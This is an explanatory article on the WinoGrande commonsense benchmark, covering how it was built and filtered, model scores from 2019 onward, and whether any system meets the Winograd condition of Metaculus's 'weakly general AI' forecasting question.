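# WinoGrande and the Winograd criterion in AGI forecasting

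## What is WinoGrande, and what was it built to test?

WinoGrande is a set of 43,972 short English fill-in-the-blank problems, each with two possible answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *WINOGRANDE* (2019). They wanted to find out whether language models had common sense or had only learned to exploit patterns in earlier tests, chiefly the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a few hundred problems that experts wrote by hand. WinoGrande became part of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the whole range of human cognitive abilities, in January 2020. That month, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus made 90% accuracy on WinoGrande, or on a comparable dataset, one of four conditions for "weakly general AI".

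### Winograd schemas and the Turing test

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the pronoun "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers rely instead on knowing how objects fit into containers, and most never notice that the pronoun was ambiguous.

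The name honours the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed turning such pairs into an exam for machines. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) made the full case for this exam as an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell from a typed conversation that it is a machine.

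They objected to the Turing test mainly because it rewards deception. To answer "How tall are you?" a machine has to invent a height. Free conversation also makes it easy to evade questions. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test, programs filled their five minutes with jokes, puns and canned small talk and seldom answered a question directly. Judges could disagree about the same transcript, too. The chatbot Eugene Goostman became the standard example. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz write in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that it convinced ten of thirty judges it was human after five minutes, which they attribute to its skill at shallow talk. A question with two possible answers prevents this kind of evasion, and anyone with an answer key can grade it.

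An examiner picks one sentence at random from each schema's pair. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun would get one sentence in every pair right and the other wrong, so its expected score is exactly 50%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*that any clue that does not depend on the changed word favors the same answer in both sentences, and so must mislead in one of them.

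Clues that do depend on the changed word are harder to exclude. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a reader can tell who "they" are without the rest of the sentence, because pills cannot be pregnant. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the answer can be guessed from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together in print. Levesque and colleagues ruled out both kinds of clue, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reveal the answers.

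They set the pass mark at near-human accuracy, presumably close to 100%. For the contest that followed, Morgenstern and colleagues set the prize threshold at 90% or three percentage points below the agreement among human annotators, whichever was higher. The contest ran once, in 2016, and the best entrant scored 58% on a preliminary round of ordinary pronoun problems.

Good schemas were slow to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the public collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour. The collection eventually grew to 285 problems, and researchers usually report results on the first 273.

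### Right answers, perhaps for the wrong reasons

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text by predicting missing or upcoming words, then caught up very quickly. In Kocijan and colleagues' timeline, systems based on Google's BERT model did no better on one variant of the WSC in 2018 than a program that always gave the most common answer. By May 2019 a model had reached 72.5% on the 273 problems, and in June another reached 89.0% on that variant.

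A *fine-tuned score* is the accuracy of a model that researchers have trained further on examples from the benchmark's training set. A *prompted score* is the accuracy of a general model without that extra training, given each problem in a prompt either with no examples (zero-shot) or after a few solved ones (few-shot). *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's figure of 87.5% for GPT-4 on WinoGrande, which is a few-shot score. The high scores of 2019 mostly came from models with further training on Winograd-style problems.

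Sakaguchi and colleagues asked whether such models had acquired common sense or were getting the right answers "but for *wrong* reasons". Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) had already found some evidence of the latter. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, they judged that word association alone could settle 13.5% of the WSC, despite its Google-proof rule. In one such problem, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof, because people rarely talk about repairing trees. The best model they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 91.9% on the problems that word association could settle and 65.7% on the others.

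Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in the 131 problems where a swap still made sense (for example, Emma passing the ball to Janie becomes Janie passing it to Emma). The right answer swaps too, so a system that follows the whole sentence should do equally well. The same GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and that of an ensemble of 14 older language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to guessing.

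This is decent evidence that some WSC answers leaked, though the leak from word association was small. On the GPT-2 figures, the easy problems raised the overall score by only about 3.5 points, far too little to explain a result of 90%. Sakaguchi and colleagues also suspected that people who write many problems fall into habits without noticing, which a model can learn.

### Writing the problems

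They therefore wanted a much larger dataset, screened for giveaways by an algorithm as well as by people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, $0.40 for each pair of sentences they wrote. Because people who invent pairs from nothing tend to repeat themselves, each worker received a random article from the how-to site WikiHow, picked a word from it, and had to use that word in both sentences. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, and others were about two physical objects. The workers produced about 77,000 questions.

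Three other workers then checked each question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words right around the pronoun were not enough to answer it. About 53,000 questions, or 68%, passed.

WinoGrande problems have a blank where the WSC has a pronoun, and the solver picks which of two names or nouns fills it. Sakaguchi and colleagues thought this change made the task no easier for a model.

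### How AfLite filters them

Human checkers look at one question at a time, so they can't see a pattern that only shows up across thousands. AfLite, the filtering algorithm, looks for such patterns. It works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text. To get them, Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 6,000 questions and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved variant of BERT (5,000 for training, 1,000 for validation). They discarded those 6,000 afterwards and had the tuned model compute embeddings for the remaining 47,000. AfLite then proceeds in rounds:

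1. Split the remaining problems at random into 10,000 for training and a held-out rest. Train a linear classifier, which can only weigh the numbers in an embedding and add them up, on the 10,000. Use it to predict the answers to the held-out problems.
2. Repeat with a new random split each time, until 64 classifiers have made their predictions.
3. Score each problem: the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made while it was held out.
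4. Rank the problems by score and remove the top 500, skipping any with a score below 0.75.
5. Begin the next round with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 problems, or when no more than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each split holds out 37,000 of the 47,000 problems, so a given problem is held out in about 64 × 37/47 ≈ 50 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers predict its answer correctly 45 times out of 50, it scores 0.9 and AfLite can remove it, provided its score is among the 500 highest. With 35 correct predictions, it scores 0.7 and stays for at least that round. The scores become less precise as the pool shrinks. When about 12,000 problems are left, each is held out only about a dozen times, and nine correct predictions out of twelve are enough to reach the threshold.

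AfLite removed 500 problems a round, so the filtering took close to 70 rounds. It left 12,282 problems, more than the minimum of 10,000, so AfLite must have stopped because too few problems still reached the threshold.

Some of the rejected sentences show what the algorithm detected. In one, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. Its twin replaces "exciting" with "dull". The positive word goes with the liked object and the negative word with the ignored one, so a model can answer by matching tone instead of reasoning. A filter based on word counts would have trouble finding this pattern, because no single word indicates the answer.

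Sakaguchi and colleagues also measured the effect on the whole set. Before filtering, the embeddings of problems whose answer was option 1 were visibly separate from those whose answer was option 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between the two groups was 2.53 along the main axis of variation. Removing problems at random reduced it to 2.51, a filter based on word statistics to 2.42, and AfLite to 0.12. The comparison with the other two methods is useful, but a large drop was to be expected because AfLite used the same embeddings to choose which problems to remove.

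AfLite may remove sound questions along with flawed ones. It discards questions that a classifier can answer from RoBERTa's embeddings, and RoBERTa had already trained on 5,000 similar questions when it produced those embeddings. AfLite removes a question whether the classifier succeeds because the sentence contains a superficial clue or because RoBERTa had in some sense solved the question and its embedding reflected that. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) nonetheless supplied a theoretical justification for the method and extended it to other language and image datasets.

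Sakaguchi and colleagues divided the 12,282 problems that passed the AfLite filter into a training set of 9,248, a development set of 1,267 (many papers call it the validation set) and a test set of 1,767. They also released 31,690 problems that AfLite had filtered out, as extra training data. That brought the full training set to 40,938 problems and the whole collection to 43,972.

The AfLite filter sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and about a third of the 12,282 problems have no partner sentence. These problems lack the WSC's guarantee that a clue unrelated to the changed word must fail half the time. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original challenge, think the crowd-written schemas are often flawed in other ways too.

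Sakaguchi and colleagues kept the test set's answers private to guard against *contamination*, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score without any gain in ability. The WSC had no such protection, and its problems had been on the web for years. Gevers and colleagues cite counts showing that 58.2% of them were in RedPajama and around 30% in The Pile, two large text collections for training language models. Because the WinoGrande test answers are private, many researchers report accuracy on the development set instead. According to one study that Gevers and colleagues cite, only 1.1% of that set had appeared online or in a large web archive between December 2020 and October 2023.

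### The results in 2019

People found the filtered problems easy. Sakaguchi and colleagues took the majority answer of three crowd workers for each question and measured human accuracy at 94.0% on the test set. One worker alone would probably have scored somewhat lower, because a majority vote corrects individual mistakes. RoBERTa, the best model, reached 79.1% after fine-tuning on all 40,938 training problems, and BERT reached 64.9%. A system that searched the web for evidence and an ensemble of older language models both scored about 50%, which is chance.

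Sakaguchi and colleagues tested for simple word association by also training BERT and RoBERTa on only the words around the blank. BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, so those words were not enough to find the answer, at least for these models.

RoBERTa's accuracy depended heavily on how much it had to train on:

| Training problems | RoBERTa's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
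| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

By extrapolation, Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the models of the day would need more than 118,000 training problems to match people.

The WinoGrande paper reports an odd result in a footnote. BERT and RoBERTa stayed at chance when trained only on the 9,248 training problems that had survived AfLite. Yet RoBERTa reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 problems from the full training set, the large majority of which AfLite had rejected. RoBERTa seems to have learned mostly from problems that the filter had removed as too predictable. Those problems may just be easier to learn from, or they may contain patterns that still help on part of the filtered test. The 2019 experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

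Sakaguchi and colleagues' project page for the first version of WinoGrande gives different figures: 43,985 problems, a best model score of 61.6% and a human score of 90.8%. The paper's second version, from November 2019, replaced them with the numbers above.

The result that drew wider attention was on the older test, the WSC. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, and it scored 90.1% on the 273 WSC problems. The same model scored 83.1% after training on an older set of 1,886 student-written problems. Humans scored 92.1% on the WSC in an earlier study and 96.5% in Sakaguchi and colleagues' own. They called the 90.1% "zero-shot" because the model had not trained on the WSC. The term now usually describes prompting, and a model trained on some 40,000 closely related problems is much closer to the fine-tuned case.

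Sakaguchi and colleagues advised taking their own record on the WSC "with a grain of salt". Training on WinoGrande might have taught the model some common sense, but it might equally have taught the model quirks that the two datasets share, and either would raise the WSC score. Training on WinoGrande first also raised RoBERTa's score from 86.4% to 90.6% on COPA, a test about causes and effects with a quite different format. They took that as a sign that some commonsense knowledge had carried over, but left open how much of the improvement was real.

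Researchers usually built a fixed benchmark dataset and worked on it for years. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that benchmarks in general should instead use *dynamic* datasets, with algorithms composing harder problems as the models improved.

They hoped to avoid *saturation*, the point at which leading systems score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected statistical error in that gap, giving a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. On a test of 1,767 problems, the size of WinoGrande's, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 89% would give R ≈ 0.47 and an index of about 0.80, which they class as high. The index does not take human performance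 into account. Models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another, or they can have similar scores well below what is achievable, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Keeping the test set private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 had private test sets, so the evidence for this is weak. Their advice to designers includes using larger test sets and, much as Sakaguchi and colleagues urged in 2019, replacing the problems regularly.

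## What does the Metaculus question require, and how has it changed?

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast events such as elections and advances in AI. For a question about when something will happen, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates, and Metaculus combines these into a community forecast. The question resolves once an event meets the question's *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for settling it.

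A user listed as Anthony opened the weak-AGI question, number 3479, on 18 January 2020, about two months after the second version of the WinoGrande paper. The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and forecasters can pick any date up to 2200.

### Four tests for one system

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the full text as it stood in March 2023. To count, an AI had to be "a single unified software system" that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

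1. **Turing test.** Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Nobody ever won that prize.
2. **Winograd criterion.** Score "90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", for example WinoGrande or a comparable dataset on which people score at least 90%.
3. **SAT mathematics.** Reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020. The system gets only images of the exam pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
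4. **Montezuma's Revenge.** Learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

"Unified" means that the system could, for example, explain its reasoning on a Winograd schema or talk about what is on the screen while it plays. Anthony wanted to rule out a system that merely wires together a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player, so three different models that each pass one test would not count as a weakly general AI either.

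The question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets all four conditions, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it is able to. The second way is much less demanding, since a company could resolve the question with an announcement, without publishing test results, as long as nobody objected. If people disagree about a system, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

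The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judges accept the system only later. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put some probability on past dates.

The question does require somebody to build the system, though. AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020) quotes a looser rule from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year, whether or not it chose to. Under a rule like that, the weak-AGI question might well have resolved by now. No lab has much reason to test one model on an old SAT, a Loebner-style interview and a 1984 video game.

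### From "AGI" to "weakly general AI"

The question originally had a grander title. One of its old web addresses still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system", although by December 2024 Metaculus showed the present title there. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the question in February 2021 as a forecast of the "first AGI". It listed the same four tests and said that passing them would be easier than being fully human-level. The question had its new name by January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reposted it, so Metaculus must have changed the title between the two posts.

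The tests stayed the same, so a 2021 forecast of "AGI" and a 2023 forecast of "weakly general AI" are about the same event. People who compare headlines from the two periods can easily miss this.

The new name also helps distinguish the question from number 5121, which is about the first "general AI system", without the "weakly", and sets harder tests. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) already treated the two as a pair. In October 2025 the median forecast for the stronger question was June 2033, more than five years after the one for weak AGI. The stronger question's median is now November 2030, and the gap has shrunk to a little over three years. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and the latest median is 28.

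The SAT condition did change in substance. In a March 2023 comment under Leong's post, Erich Grunewald quoted a limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but by February 2026 the limit was gone. It is unclear exactly when or why it was removed, but it had become almost impossible to check. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which very probably include more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom publish a list of the contents. On a strict reading, the limit could have disqualified every leading model, however good it was at mathematics.

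Dropping it means a model may have seen the exam before being tested on it, and this contamination could raise its score.

The Winograd criterion had the same wording before the change of title and in March 2023, down to the "e.g." in front of WinoGrande.

### What forecasters expected

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
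| March 2023 | mid-2025 | not given | Leong |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | not given | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

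Between early 2021 and early 2023, the median forecast moved more than ten years earlier. For the next three years it stayed roughly two years ahead of the current date. It was a little over two years away in March 2023 and two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and March 2026, when it stood at April 2028. The gap then narrowed, and by July 2026 the median had moved earlier, to September 2027.

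The last row comes from an undated listing archived on 26 October 2026, so the forecast may be somewhat older.

A forecast isn't refuted when its median date passes without the event, because it put half of its probability on later dates. But Metaculus's record on AI was not impressive in 2023. In a comment under Leong's post, Vasco Grilo gave the community's average Brier scores for resolved questions. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On AI questions, the community scored 0.240 six months before resolution and 0.254 a year before, close to the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. On questions of all kinds, it scored 0.127 and 0.145. The AI scores are weak evidence because they rest on only 21 and 13 questions, and they don't directly measure the accuracy of date forecasts.

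When a trader on the prediction site Manifold set up *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. Another trader bet on "no" because of the fine print, citing the game and the word "unified".

### The Turing test and the SAT

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to do both. This is a weak objection, since later models are generally better than both, but strictly someone still has to show that one system can do it.

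The Turing condition doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the number of judges. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay from early 2025, gives the length as two hours, but that figure comes from question 5121. An ordinary chatbot would fail any such test by default, because it tells people that it is an AI and refuses requests in a way few people would. A tester would first have to instruct it to pose as a person, which the conditions don't forbid.

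There is little doubt that AI systems can reach the 75th percentile on the SAT. According to Blockchain.News, GPT-4 scored well above that in 2023, in the 90th percentile. That figure is for the SAT in general, while the condition requires the system to read the mathematics section from images. The limit on training data was the more serious obstacle, and it no longer applies.

### Montezuma's Revenge

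The player guides an explorer through the rooms of a pyramid, climbing ladders, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. Points are rare, and one wrong jump is fatal, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no sign that it is making progress.

Specialised programs got past this years ago. *Atari early* reports that Agent57, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat the human baseline on all 57 of the usual Atari test games in 2020. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score on Montezuma's Revenge by February 2023 from a program without built-in knowledge of the game. The answer was 43,791, about nine times a common human baseline of 4,753. (The 35 forecasters had a median of 1.08 million, some 25 times too high.)

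None of these programs could discuss a Winograd schema, so they fail the "unified" condition. Agent57 also needed far too much practice. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, and Agent57 trained on billions.

General models had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven Atari games without training it on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified that it had to fetch the key, but it failed to carry out the moves and scored 0.

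The Operator essay argues that the game condition was already met "per its original intention" in early 2025, but I don't think its test supports this. The author gave Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, a much simpler platform game with written instructions. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool by itself but got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. It finished the game only after the author told it to keep pressing the button.

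The simplified game left out most of the difficulty of seeing and moving, but the condition explicitly requires a system to play from the screen.

Newer models play Atari games better. *AtariBench* (2026) compared nine general models on 20 games, some at several levels of thinking effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks. But each run lasted 30 seconds, which is far too short to show whether a model can explore a pyramid.

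The closest attempt so far came in September 2026, when the investor Joey Krug had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Montezuma's Revenge. The game paused while the model thought, and the run stopped at level 3.

Whether the pauses matter depends on how one reads "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". If a system has to keep up with the game as a person does, Astra did not qualify. But the word "equivalent" suggests a limit on the amount of play, measured at normal speed, and the emulators researchers use normally wait for a program's next move. This reading seems better, and under it the pauses do not count against Astra.

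A player can finish a level without entering all 24 rooms on its map, because some rooms on the bottom row lead nowhere. Reaching level 3 is therefore impressive but does not prove that Astra explored the whole map. To qualify, the run would also need to have used only the screen image as input, not the game's memory, and to have taken under 100 hours of play, including any earlier practice.

Even a run that met all of this would satisfy only one of the four conditions. Krug is not Astra's developer, so the run could count only as a demonstration, and a full demonstration requires the same system to also pass the other three tests. OpenAI could shorten the process by credibly stating that Astra can pass all four.

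The Metaculus listing archived on 26 October 2026 still showed a live forecast for the weak-AGI question and no "Resolved" label. Other questions in the list had that label, including one on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that it was AGI, which resolved "No".

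## When did AI systems pass 90%, and which scores count?

Models fine-tuned on WinoGrande had passed 90% by February 2022, about two years after the weak-AGI question opened. General models given only a prompt appear to have taken until May 2023. Whether either result satisfies the Winograd criterion depends on how one reads three parts of its wording that are open to dispute.

### Fine-tuned scores

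By May 2020, Google's T5 model had passed RoBERTa's 2019 score of 79.1%. Its 84.6% was the best fine-tuned score at the time, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) reported the next record, 86.6%, for UNICORN, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that was trained on five other commonsense tests before WinoGrande. This score is the area under a learning curve, which is roughly the model's average accuracy over training sets of different sizes. It is easy to misread because the paper's other scores are accuracies.

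RoBERTa's 2019 results show how much the two measures can differ. If its five training sizes, each about four times the one before, are spaced evenly, the area under the curve is about 66.4%, almost 13 points below its accuracy with the full training set. UNICORN's accuracy with the full training set must therefore have been higher than the 86.6% area under its curve, and may well have passed 90% in March 2021.

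The first unambiguous case is *ST-MoE* (2022), in which Google researchers fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model with 269 billion parameters. Only some parts of such a model process any given word. The model scored 96.1% on the development set, above the 94.0% that people scored on the test set.

| Date | Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2020 | T5 | 84.6% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
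| March 2021 | T5-Large, a smaller T5 | 77.0% | Lourie and colleagues |
| March 2021 | T5-Large, trained on five related tests first | 78.7% | Lourie and colleagues |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-L, trained on many tasks together | 81.7% | *ST-MoE* |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 96.1% | *ST-MoE* |

### Prompted scores

Prompted models were far behind at that point. GPT-3 had scored 77.7% with several examples in its prompt, and the best zero-shot score listed in *ST-MoE* was 73.4%, from Google's GLaM.

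| Date | Prompted model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | none | 70.2% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | one | 73.2% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | several | 77.7% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| 2021 | GLaM | none | 73.4% | *ST-MoE* |
| April 2022 | PaLM | five | 85.1% | Google |
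| March 2023 | GPT-4 | several | 87.5% | Gevers and colleagues |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | five | 90.9% | Google |

Google's PaLM 2 seems to have been the first prompted model to reach 90%. Some later models scored lower. Gevers and colleagues list 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B, both of which anyone can download and run.

Published WinoGrande scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Good models already score around 90% and people score 94%, so a lab learns little from running the test again. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) still cites the dataset, alongside newer and harder tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

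### What does 90% mean?

Each WinoGrande problem has two options, so guessing alone gives a score of about 50%. If a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the problems and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 90% therefore corresponds to knowing 80% of the answers, GPT-4's 87.5% to knowing 75%, GPT-3's 77.7% to 55%, and the human score of 94% to 88%. These figures are rough, because a system can also be confidently wrong and some of the problems are flawed.

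A score also depends on which problems happen to be in the set. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.84 percentage points for a score of 90% on the 1,267 development problems. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would score between about 88.3% and 91.7% on 95% of samples of that size.

GPT-4's 87.5% falls outside that range, about 32 correct answers short of the 1,141 needed. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would score that low only two or three times in a thousand.

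This calculation treats every problem as independent, although many come in pairs. In the worst case, a model would always get both sentences of a pair right or both wrong. The standard error would then be about 1.1 points, less than half the 2.5-point gap, so 87.5% is still distinguishable from 90%.

GPT-4 may still have been capable of 90%, because the way researchers put the questions can change a score by more than the 2.5 points it fell short. GPT-3 scored 7.5 points higher on WinoGrande when its prompt included examples. Examples can also lower a score. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, scored 66.1% on the WSC with no examples and 58.5% with three.

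The older GPT-3 had scored 88.3% on the WSC with no examples in the prompt, 22 points more than gpt-3.5-turbo. The format of the test is a likelier explanation for this gap than gpt-3.5-turbo being that much worse at understanding pronouns. OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting each candidate in place of the pronoun and checking which one made the rest of the sentence more probable, rather than asking the model to write out an answer. In the version of the WSC in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the model instead has to judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. GPT-3 scored 80.1% on this version and 88.6% in the other format, with examples in the prompt both times.

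The Winograd criterion does not specify a format, a prompt or a number of attempts. It requires only that a system be "able to score" 90%, so the best result from any reasonable prompt should count. It also doesn't require statistical confidence, so PaLM 2's 90.9% passes even though its true accuracy could be slightly under 90%. A system would need to score about 91.4% on the development set to rule that out at the usual 95% level.

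### Does the original WSC count?

The criterion specifies a "robust version" of the WSC, such as WinoGrande or a comparable dataset. There is a decent argument that the original 273 problems qualify, since people score well over 90% on them, as the criterion requires, and experts wrote them by hand. If "robust" means well made, the original is arguably the better test, because Kocijan and colleagues say that WinoGrande's crowd-written schemas do not come close to meeting Levesque's guidelines.

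The timing counts heavily against this reading. In November 2019, two months before the weak-AGI question opened, the paper that introduced WinoGrande reported that RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the WSC. If the original counted, Anthony would have written a condition that a published model had already met. "A robust version" much more naturally means one that fixes the original's weaknesses.

The two tests also differ in difficulty. GPT-3's few-shot scores were 88.6% on the WSC and 77.7% on WinoGrande. An 11-point gap is too large for the two datasets to be "comparable" for a 90% threshold, so the original WSC should not count.

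Scores on the SuperGLUE version have a stronger claim to count. Kocijan and colleagues report that its test problems came from a collection of schemas that had not been released before, so models were less likely to have seen them. The best score by a fine-tuned model had reached 93.8% by May 2020 and 97.3% by early 2022. However, the test set has only about 145 problems, so the standard error at 90% is 2.5 points.

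Ernest Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 for the Winograd contest and kept them in reserve, and these may be an even cleaner test. They were still unpublished when Kocijan and colleagues described them, and no model can have memorised them as long as they stay private. But a test of 60 problems has a standard error of almost four points, far too large to separate 88% from 92%. As Kocijan and colleagues argue, 100 schemas are plenty for telling a program that guesses from a person who gets 95% right, but a threshold of 90% needs a much larger set once models score close to it.

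### May a model train on WinoGrande?

The Winograd criterion does not restrict training data, and the original SAT condition suggests that this omission was deliberate. In the text reprinted by Our World in Data, Anthony limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but specified that other collections of mathematics problems were "fair game". Anthony could easily have added a restriction for the Winograd test as well. The SAT limit has since been removed, so the current question does not restrict training data for either test.

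The state of the field in January 2020 supports the same reading. WinoGrande came with its own training set and GPT-3 was still four months away, so anyone who spoke then of scoring 90% on the benchmark most likely meant a fine-tuned model.

The argument against counting fine-tuned scores appeals to the purpose of the test. Kocijan and colleagues see no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas. They wanted the challenge to test programs that could already work out what pronouns refer to. Practice on thousands of similar problems may also teach a model the habits of the people who wrote the problems. These are good reasons to give a fine-tuned score less weight as evidence of ability, but weaker reasons to say it doesn't meet the criterion, because the criterion's text has no rule against fine-tuning.

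### Does the same system have to do everything?

ST-MoE's 96.1% on WinoGrande does not meet the weak-AGI question's requirement for a single unified system. The experiments fine-tuned what *ST-MoE* calls "different models for each task", so the copy that earned this score was not the one that answered trivia questions or summarised news articles. It also could not have explained its answers in conversation.

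In those years, a model trained on several tasks was often less accurate than one trained on a single task. When Lourie and colleagues trained T5-Large on WinoGrande and five other commonsense tests at once, its WinoGrande accuracy fell from 77.0% to 72.1%. They got better results by training on the other tests first and then on WinoGrande alone, but that again produces a model specialized for WinoGrande.

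The best argument for counting fine-tuned models is that the "unified" clause restricts the finished system, not its training. A developer could add WinoGrande's training problems to a general chatbot's training data, and the result would still be one system that can also talk, do mathematics and play games. This argument seems right, as long as the same version of the model is tested on WinoGrande and on the other three conditions. The difference between fine-tuned and prompted scores then matters less than it first appears to, because a prompted model may have seen thousands of WinoGrande problems during its ordinary training.

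A score of at least 90% counts if a general system achieved it on WinoGrande or a test about as hard, whatever the system was trained on. By this standard, ST-MoE's score does not count, and PaLM 2 is the first model in the tables to meet the Winograd criterion. PaLM 2 handled only text, so it could not have read the SAT from images or played an Atari game from the screen.

There appears to be no official ruling on any of these readings.

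### Did GPT-3 meet the criterion?

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick listed the Atari game as the only unmet criterion and credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd one. He returned to the subject on 10 March, citing a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert with the same list, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). A trader on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had already declared every criterion met except the Turing test and "unification". Another trader replied that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree, but did not dispute that the Winograd criterion had been met.

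GPT-3's published scores do not support crediting it with passing 90%. Its best WinoGrande result was 77.7%, more than 150 correct answers short of 90% on the development set. That gap is over 14 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, GPT-3 scored 80.1%.

GPT-3 came closest to 90% on the original WSC, where its best score was 89.7%, or 245 of 273 problems. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, or 246 problems, the minimum needed to pass. The standard error on a test this small is 1.8 points, so the two models are tied, and it would be pedantic to pass one and fail the other if the WSC counted.

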